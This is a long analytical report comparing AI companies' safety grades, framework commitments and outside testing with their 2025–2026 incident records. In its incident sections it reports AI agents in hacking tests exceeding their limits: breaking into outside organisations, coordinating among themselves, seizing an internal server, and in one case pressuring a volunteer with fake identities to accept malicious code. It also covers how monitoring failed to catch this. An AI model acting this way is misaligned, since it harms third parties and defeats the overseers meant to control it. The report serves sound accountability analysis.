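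SaferAI ranks Meta above Google DeepMind, and the index ranks them the other way round, because SaferAI looks only at frameworks while the index also considers research, testing and disclosure, where Google DeepMind is well ahead. Stelling and colleagues write that Meta's framework gives more detail on how a risk could turn into harm and how the company will monitor its models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more noncommittal phrases. Even on frameworks alone, the two are nearly level. SaferAI's four group scores average 21.25% for Meta and 20.5% for Google DeepMind, and raising Google DeepMind by 25 points on two criteria of average weight would about close the gap. The index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C for its framework and Meta a C-.

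The two scorecards are not fully independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared its evidence, but the institute's own reviewers set the grades. This overlap can't explain most of the agreement, because the index would rank the five companies in the same order without the safety frameworks domain. A more serious problem is that both groups worry about catastrophic risk and read many of the same company documents. Their agreement suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on one group's method, but it can't show that companies with better documents are safer.

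### What the expert graders rely on

The definitions of the index's 37 indicators give a first idea of how much incidents count. Only one, on major safety incidents and how companies responded, is wholly about events. Three others are partly about events: military use of AI, treatment of whistleblowers, and companies' record of reporting serious incidents to governments. Four are scores on safety benchmarks, and six concern how a company tests its models or lets others test them. The other 23 cover topics such as published policies, safeguards, research and voluntary commitments.

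If reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally, the indicator on major incidents would make up a ninth of its domain's score, or about 2% of the overall score. The four indicators that involve events would together make up just under 10% of the overall score. But reviewers set their own weights, and a single shocking case may influence them far more than these percentages suggest.

The reviewers' comments suggest that well-known incidents sometimes affect grades. In the current harms domain, reviewers cited the sexualized images that people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. They also cited lawsuits over deaths linked to Character.AI, a chatbot company with ties to Google, and a $375 million penalty against Meta in a child-safety case. They criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including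 the reported link to the school strike in Minab, Iran. The Future of Life Institute says such harms lowered the grades of companies that had done well on benchmarks.

Reviewers also cited particular events in the governance domain, where one faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticizing the company. Most comments on risk assessment and safety frameworks were not about particular events. Reviewers complained that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, that thresholds were vague, and that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisers.

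The grades followed events only loosely. After December, the institute added the indicators on major incidents and military use to the current harms domain, which might have been expected to lower the grades of companies with prominent incidents. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a better grade in that domain, two got a worse one and two stayed the same. Anthropic rose from C+ to B- in the edition that criticized its military work, and OpenAI rose from C- to C despite the lawsuits. One reason may be that reviewers already knew about some of these harms in December, when they urged OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides. Changes in benchmark results may also have hidden the effect of the new indicators.

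Anthropic's safety framework is a similar case. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a version that weakened its promise to pause development. One reviewer wrote that this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's grade for its framework still rose from C+ to B-, and reviewers praised its detailed definitions and provisions for outside review. Experts who read the whole document apparently gave these features more weight than the weakened promise, which drew the harshest criticism.

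People who read about the scorecard in the news may get a different impression, because coverage can reduce a systematic assessment to one memorable fact. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opened an article on the July edition with the school in Minab before describing Anthropic's lead in five of the six domains. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, covered the December edition under a headline about the very low existential safety grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

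### Why xAI fell and Meta rose

xAI and Meta both had well-publicized troubles between the two editions, so the changes in their grades are a useful test. The December grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025).

| Domain | xAI, December | xAI, July | Meta, December | Meta, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- | D | D+ |
| Current harms | F | F | D+ | D- |
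| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | D | F | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | C | D | D- | D+ |
| Overall score | 1.17 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |

xAI's best-known incident of the period was the flood of sexualized images from Grok, some of them depicting children. It can account for little of the company's fall from fourth place to seventh. The incident belongs under current harms, where xAI already had an F. An F covers every score below 0.7, so xAI's grade in that domain could have dropped by at most 0.7 points, which would take about 0.12 off its overall score. The overall score fell by 0.52. The biggest drops in letter grade were in governance and information sharing.

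Meta's grade for current harms got worse, and reviewers mentioned the $375 million penalty and its chatbots' sexual conversations with minors. But Meta improved in four other domains and rose from sixth place to fourth. It had published a more detailed safety framework and done more testing, both internally and with outsiders. The change in rank overstates the improvement. In December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, and by July all of Meta's close rivals had fallen below 1.10, so Meta would have come fourth even if its score had not changed.

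Reviewers' tastes may also have contributed, since two members of the December panel had left by July and a new one had joined. But the new indicators on incidents and military use can't explain Meta's rise, because both are in the one domain where its grade fell.

### What companies gain by answering questions

xAI and Meta also changed places in another respect. xAI answered the institute's survey in December but not in July, while Meta did the reverse. No other company in both editions changed its behavior.

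In December, the five companies that answered took the top five of eight places. In July, a slightly different five answered and took the top five of nine. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this result would be 1 in 56 in December and 1 in 126 in July.

Answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If all ten had equal weight, going from an F to an A on that indicator would add 4 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points, to a company's overall score. That is more than the 0.02 that separated Meta from fifth place in December, but far less than xAI lost by July. Answering can also help indirectly. The survey has 16 questions about whistleblowing, for example, so a company that doesn't answer leaves reviewers with less evidence on governance. Companies that take safety more seriously may also be more willing to answer, so the pattern doesn't prove that answering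 raises grades.

Still, a company can clearly improve its grades by disclosing more about work it already does. Stelling and colleagues defend this feature by arguing that the scores cover only commitments that companies ought to make public. That is a good defense if the scores are meant to hold companies accountable, since nobody can hold a company to a secret promise. It is weaker if readers want to know which company is least likely to cause harm, because a careful company that discloses little will look worse than it is.

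This problem is greatest for Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that it scores companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates AI. In 2026 the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help them compare companies more fairly, but it did not tell them how much credit to give a company for obeying the law.

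Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret a lack of information. Some found "not much to evaluate" on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. All three got an F. Meta got a D+ despite a documented record of suppressing dissent, because it also had policies that reviewers could credit.

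## Checks of what companies actually do

A company can earn credit on a scorecard for a policy that nobody there follows. Checking whether it follows the policy requires comparing its promises with its later actions, or testing its models. Researchers have done both for the leading companies. Their work goes further than SaferAI's scoring of framework texts, but most of it still depends on what a company publishes or lets outsiders see.

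### What companies promised the White House

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to search their models for dangerous flaws, protect their model weights and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. xAI did not sign, so it has no score.

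The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic means little. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators and Anthropic 24. Two researchers independently scored every company and initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about seven per company. The whole team settled each disagreement by discussion, and one different decision could have tied the two companies.

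A score of zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company, not that it broke the promise. This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on all three indicators, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses. (The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right. Five companies scored above zero and none met all three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 10 out of 48, or about 21%.)

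A high score can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images, but many of them don't make models that generate either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it.

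### What companies promised in Seoul

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in early 2025, that stated which risks it would consider intolerable. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the intolerable level. More companies signed later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

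Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Twelve companies had done so when SaferAI scored them in 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and two more, IBM and Samsung, that published something narrower. The two counts suggest that about 12 of 20 companies kept their promise to publish one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one, so this check does not help to rank them.

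It is much harder to check whether a company has kept its promise about intolerable risks. Stelling and colleagues gave each of the 12 companies a score below 25% for how it defines the risk it will accept. Many frameworks use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so outsiders cannot tell when a company has exceeded its own limit.

The companies also promised in Seoul to be open about how they carried out their commitments. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and didn't publish its system card until the following month. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025, several weeks before publishing its card. When a card is late, people use the model before outsiders can read about its risks. A company may still have tested a model that has no card, though, and publishing a card doesn't mean the tests found no problems. xAI published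 a card for a later model, Grok 4.1, but the Future of Life Institute reported that this model showed more deception and manipulation than before and that xAI had set no formal threshold for either.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Under the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

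Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. These are the main differences.

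| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model too dangerous for the available safeguards | Anthropic would pause, but could lower its requirements if a rival was about to build a similar model without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic promises a delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all rivals with such models have strong safeguards |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | A requirement for Anthropic at higher levels of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
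| Existing safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do |

The new promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. For now, these are models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were less decisive than it expected. For example, its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible, since the research organization RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was not yet achievable. In the policy itself, Anthropic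 argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Williams and Freund say Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any AI company's safety promises. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, told TIME that the company now saw its safety planning as a matter of "triage", since models were improving faster than the methods for assessing and reducing their risks (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

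Williams and Freund take a middle position. They think Anthropic let people believe the old pledge was binding, even though a footnote allowed exceptions. They point out that a pause would have been a much more convincing warning than a published report. But they prefer an honest, weaker promise to one the company would not keep, and they value the regular risk reports that Anthropic now has to publish.

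In February, Anthropic changed how it may act in the future but did not lower any existing safeguard. The revision is therefore a good reason to rely less on its promises, but weak evidence that its current models became more dangerous.

Outsiders can easily miss such changes. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude 4 Opus without meeting a requirement from its 2023 policy, which it had since changed. Anthropic did not highlight the change on its page of past versions, though it discussed it in a marked-up PDF linked from that page. The policy also changes often. Anthropic lists three more versions between April 2 and May 26, 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8.

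OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some of the four companies made theirs depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk relative to one another, standards could fall across the industry.

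By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all three made their support conditional on several companies in several countries stopping together on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to stop first or defined what would trigger a pause, so outsiders have nothing to check yet.

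### What outside testers are allowed to see

Companies can also let outsiders test a model before release. The Future of Life Institute used system cards and its own survey to collect the arrangements for each company's flagship model. It found that these four companies named outside testers.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased versions, including the model's written reasoning | Testers may publish after company review |
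| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and the US and UK government institutes | Versions without safety training or filters, for two to three weeks | Testers need approval to publish pre-release results |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Safety filters switched off, for two to three weeks | The company publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight firms, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Versions without safety training or filters | Not specified |

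xAI's system card for Grok 4.1 does not specify any outside testing before release. Z.ai said it had commissioned none, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. This counts less against companies that release their model weights, because outsiders can then test the model without permission. Mistral made a similar point to Axios, arguing that the scorecard penalizes open models even though independent scrutiny of them is a check on powerful companies. But if those tests reveal a serious danger, the developer cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

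Safety testing can vary a lot even when the same organization does it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability and looked for behavior that might indicate misalignment. For GPT-5.5, it also examined prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and non-public information about them. OpenAI says some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including the institute for some of its work. Private findings can lead a company to fix a problem, but they cannot directly inform public opinion.

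Payment is another possible source of bias. OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. It reports no financial ties to METR or the two government institutes, apart from giving them free use of its models. Google DeepMind also pays testers and says it checks their independence.

The timing of a test affects how much harm it could prevent. Outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company. They finished testing Muse Spark before Meta used it broadly in-house, so on this point Meta did better than OpenAI, which ranks well above it on the scorecard.

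Some companies also pay members of the public to find flaws. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new technique that reliably defeats its safeguards against harmful biological questions, and in spring 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 in a similar contest. Participants in both have to keep their findings confidential. xAI's program covers only ordinary security flaws, not the behavior of its models. Outsiders can see that a company invites people to look for problems, but they usually can't tell how many problems those people found.

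### METR's look inside four companies

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, went further than most pre-release testers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16 could deliberately harm those companies. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and received information about how staff used them.

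METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on its own without human knowledge. METR did not conclude that one had happened.

METR wrote a separate private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence was published. METR said that, except where noted in its report, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. The arrangement gave METR evidence that no scorecard had, but its main public conclusion was about the companies as a group, so readers can learn little from it about whether, for example, Google controls its agents better than OpenAI.

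### Whether test results can rank companies

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of a more direct comparison, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 model generally behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models often declined to answer, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

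Neither company came out clearly ahead, and the results differed as much between models from the same company as between companies. Each company chose the tests it ran and knew its own models better than its rival's. The exchange was valuable because a competitor has little reason to hide another company's problems, but the models tested have since been replaced.

Benchmarks give every model the same questions, which should make ranking easier, but a high score on a safety benchmark may partly reflect general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one score for general capability. That score correlated highly with scores on many safety benchmarks. A company could therefore appear to make its models safer simply by making them more capable.

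The problem did not affect every benchmark equally. Truthfulness scores tended to rise with capability, while scores for resisting attempts to bypass safeguards were much less closely related to it. In 2025 several of the same researchers introduced MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. More capable models were more accurate on it but not more honest. xAI used MASK to test Grok 4.1.

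Even a benchmark that measures the right thing may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. In its framework, Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Trials with people avoid some of these problems because they measure whether a model helps someone do harm. The Future of Life Institute describes a randomized trial, run by Panoplia Laboratories and partly funded by an industry association, in which novices did laboratory work related to a biological threat. Some had help from AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had only the internet. But Anthropic says that results from the wet-lab research it has supported remain ambiguous, and that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

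### How much outsiders have verified

Tests by outsiders are more common than outside reviews of a company's own testing. The Future of Life Institute looked for reviews in which independent experts had checked both the facts and the quality of each company's tests for dangerous abilities. It found no mention of one for any of the nine flagship models.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on earlier models. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR read the unredacted report, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report during the review, and METR (2026) published comments on both versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version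 presented its evidence clearly on the whole but needed more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating research and development.

Among the checks described here, these reviews come closest to an external audit, but they covered Anthropic's reasoning on particular risks and left out much of its other safety work. They were also voluntary. Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions are met. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

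Anthropic has also promised to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. That check will not cover whether the procedures worked. An Illinois law will require outside audits of large developers from 2028.

For now, independent checks can support only broad differences in companies' safety reputations. There is good public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let outsiders examine unreleased models, and little or none that xAI does. That is a sound reason to trust xAI less. People who trust Anthropic more than OpenAI can point to METR's published reviews, but these mainly show that Anthropic was willing to have its reasoning checked. No outside test has established that its models are less likely than OpenAI's to cause serious harm.

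## Incident records compared with safety grades

In 2026, AI companies' records of real failures did not match their safety grades. During tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best grades, broke into other organizations' computer systems. The worst known failure at xAI, which got an F, was that its chatbot Grok made sexualized images of real people on a huge scale. This does not prove that the grades ranked the companies in the wrong order, because the number of known incidents also depends on testing, detection and disclosure.

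### How incident databases count

Two public collections cover AI incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone. Most are links to news articles, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated incidents monitor. Its software scans the news for articles that seem to describe harm or danger from AI and groups those about the same event. Because both collections depend on journalists, they usually miss events that no outlet covers, and a small mishap at a famous company is more likely to be recorded than a large one at an obscure company.

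Counting entries in the AI Incident Database is a poor way to compare companies. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The database records all 19 as one incident, number 1633, and names both OpenAI and Anthropic as developers. This adds one to each company's total, although AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's model and two to OpenAI's.

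The Future of Life Institute compiled its own short record of publicly reported incidents for the July scorecard. Each lawsuit, crime or other event named in the record counts once in the totals below.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Cases up to June 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2 |
| OpenAI | C | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 6 |
| Meta | D+ | 1 |
| Z.ai | D- | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 1 |
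| xAI | F | 1 |
| DeepSeek | F | 2 |
| Mistral | F | 1 |

Companies with better grades tend to have more cases, with a rank correlation of about 0.56 between overall score and number of cases. This does not show that good grades go with bad conduct, because the cases differ in scale and in the company's role. Five of Google DeepMind's six cases are lawsuits over Character.AI, which Google describes as a separate company that designed and managed its own models. Without those five, the correlation falls to about 0.41. xAI's one case covers about 3 million images. Mistral was the victim in its case, in which hackers stole 450 of its code repositories.

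The list also has gaps. The institute's two Anthropic cases do not include a reported incident that became public well before the cutoff. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to Mythos, a model it had restricted to about 40 large firms because of its hacking ability. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg broke the story, and the outsiders got in through a system meant for Anthropic's contractors.

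### The main incidents of 2025 and 2026

This table covers the best-known cases, including a 2024 death that led to a settlement in 2026. "Out of bounds" means a model acted outside the limits its testers intended.

| Company | What happened | Type | Harm | Who found it | From event to public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (ties to Google) | Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide after using a chatbot | Harm to a user | One death; the family alleged a link | His mother | About 8 months (2024) |
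| OpenAI | Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide after using ChatGPT | Harm to a user | One death; the family alleges a link | His parents | About 4.5 months (April to August 2025) |
| Google | Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide after using Gemini | Harm to a user | One death; the family alleges a link | His family | About 5 months (October 2025 to March 2026) |
| Anthropic | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude for espionage | Misuse | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | Anthropic | About 2 months (September to November 2025) |
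| xAI | Grok made sexualized images of real people | Misuse | About 3 million images, some 23,000 of children | Users and researchers | None (January 2026) |
| OpenAI | A ChatGPT user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | Misuse | 8 people killed, nearly 30 injured | OpenAI staff flagged the user's chats | More than 8 months after OpenAI banned the account |
| Anthropic | A model broke into outside systems during a test | Out of bounds | Unauthorized access | Anthropic | 7 to 8 months (January to September 2026) |
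| Anthropic | Models broke into three organizations during tests | Out of bounds | Stolen credentials and access to company data | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest (April to July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face during a test | Out of bounds | Stolen credentials, internal data and private code | Hugging Face | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Models targeted real people and organizations during AISI's test | Out of bounds | None found | AISI | 10 days (July to August 2026) |

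Families made the chatbot deaths public by suing, and the companies dispute their claims. Google, for example, says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Character.AI settled its cases, so no court will decide whether its chatbots caused those deaths.

Nobody had to disclose the Grok images, because they appeared openly on the social network X. xAI first responded on January 4 by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. On January 15 it announced technical limits on editing images of real people, but investigators then found that the standalone Grok app could still make such images, which users could then post on X.

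In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI noticed the danger long before the public did but failed in its response. A dozen employees reportedly flagged the user's conversations as a sign of imminent risk to others and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account instead, and the user opened a second one that the company did not detect. Altman later apologized, and OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police. Meta may also have failed to act on a known danger. Court filings allege that it let minors use romantic and sexual chatbots despite repeated warnings from its own staff, though Meta says the filings rely on selected documents. The $375 million penalty that reviewers held against Meta came from a trial about the safety of its platforms for children, so it is not purely a measure of harm from AI.

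### Who noticed the break-ins

The last column of the table combines the time taken to notice an event with the time then taken to report it. OpenAI was slow to notice but quick to report, and it later published this sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team at OpenAI sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
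| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

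In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate, but it could easily suggest that OpenAI had caught the intrusion first, when Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and told the public about it. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if OpenAI was fully unaware of what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them is in doubt. The later timeline is in one way worse for OpenAI because it shows that staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI conceded that some of these could have triggered an earlier response.

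OpenAI also deserves some credit. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, and OpenAI identified the model as its own within two days of detecting the activity.

Anthropic, by contrast, discovered its break-ins by searching the records of its own hacking tests. It began the search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three incidents the next day. It notified its testing partner and the affected organizations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and carried on. In another, an unreleased model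 stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic's first account was quick but partly wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. Anyone comparing companies in August would therefore have undercounted Anthropic's incidents and described its models' behavior too mildly.

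On July 28, while the tests were still running, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended all the runs within about an hour. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and had used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI accepted part of the blame because it had deliberately allowed internet access and had no monitoring designed for that test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic's call for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely.

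### What the grades got right and wrong

Only events that the graders did not yet know about can fairly test a grade. The Grok images meet that condition and count in favor of the AI Safety Index, because xAI already had an F for current harms in December 2025, weeks before the images flooded X. One match could be luck, but the F was for the kind of harm the images caused.

By contrast, the table shows break-ins to other organizations' systems by models from only two of the nine graded companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two highest overall grades. If break-ins were unrelated to rank, the chance of those two companies being the top two would be 1 in 36. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation was made after the pattern was noticed. Still, nothing here suggests that a better overall grade means fewer break-ins.

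The existential safety grade may be a better one to use than the overall grade, because it covers, among other things, how well a company monitors and controls the models it uses internally, but it ranked companies no better. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, which would have led a reader to expect trouble. Meta, xAI and four other companies got an F, yet the table lists no comparable break-in for any of them.

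Timing also limits the comparison. At least two of Anthropic's four break-ins and the first warning signs at OpenAI came before the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, but outsiders did not know about them. The reviewers therefore graded the two highest-graded companies on incomplete incident records.

The index gave reviewers a description of OpenAI's plans for handling incidents. OpenAI had told the institute that these formal plans included escalation thresholds and on-call staff. On June 27 an alert went off, the on-call staff investigated, and the test continued. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Graders who rely on documents have almost no way to foresee that a truthfully described plan will fail in use.

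How poorly the grades match the incidents depends on which harms one considers most serious. If harm that people have already suffered matters most, the Grok images and the deaths outweigh every break-in in the table, and xAI's low grade looks reasonable. Someone mainly worried about losing control of future AI systems will care more about the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of agents worked together to get around their limits, and may reasonably think OpenAI's overall C was generous.

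### Do stronger models and riskier tests explain the pattern?

All the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. A company that never ran such tests could not have had these incidents. Five of the nine graded companies got an F or a D- for risk assessment, so they probably run fewer or less demanding hacking tests than the leaders do.

The strength of the models matters too, but it explains OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's models escaped a closed environment by finding a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models used basic methods and went through a connection that was already open, so a considerably weaker model might have done the same.

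AISI's test offers the best direct comparison, because several models faced the same challenge in the same place.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

On these figures, Anthropic's model behaved much worse than OpenAI's, the reverse of their order on the scorecard. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to several more. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

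The other five models took no unauthorized actions in 44 runs. This suggests that most of the models were less prone to this conduct than Mythos 5, but it does not show whether they were less prone than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If their true rate were the same as Sol's 1 in 35, they would still have had about a 28% chance of getting through 44 runs without an unauthorized action. At Mythos 5's rate, the chance would be about 1 in 30,000.

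AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. Even so, exposure cannot fully explain the difference between Mythos 5 and the rest in this test, because the difference remains after allowing for the number of runs.

### Do careful searches explain it?

Anthropic's count of known incidents clearly rose because it searched for them. Neither its partner nor the first victims Anthropic reached had noticed the break-ins, so without the July review the company's public record would probably still be clean. The review was a response to OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's openness increased the number of incidents known at Anthropic.

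The count also grew as the search widened. Anthropic first examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had also scanned around 40,000 records of its past tests for similar conduct that nobody had noticed.

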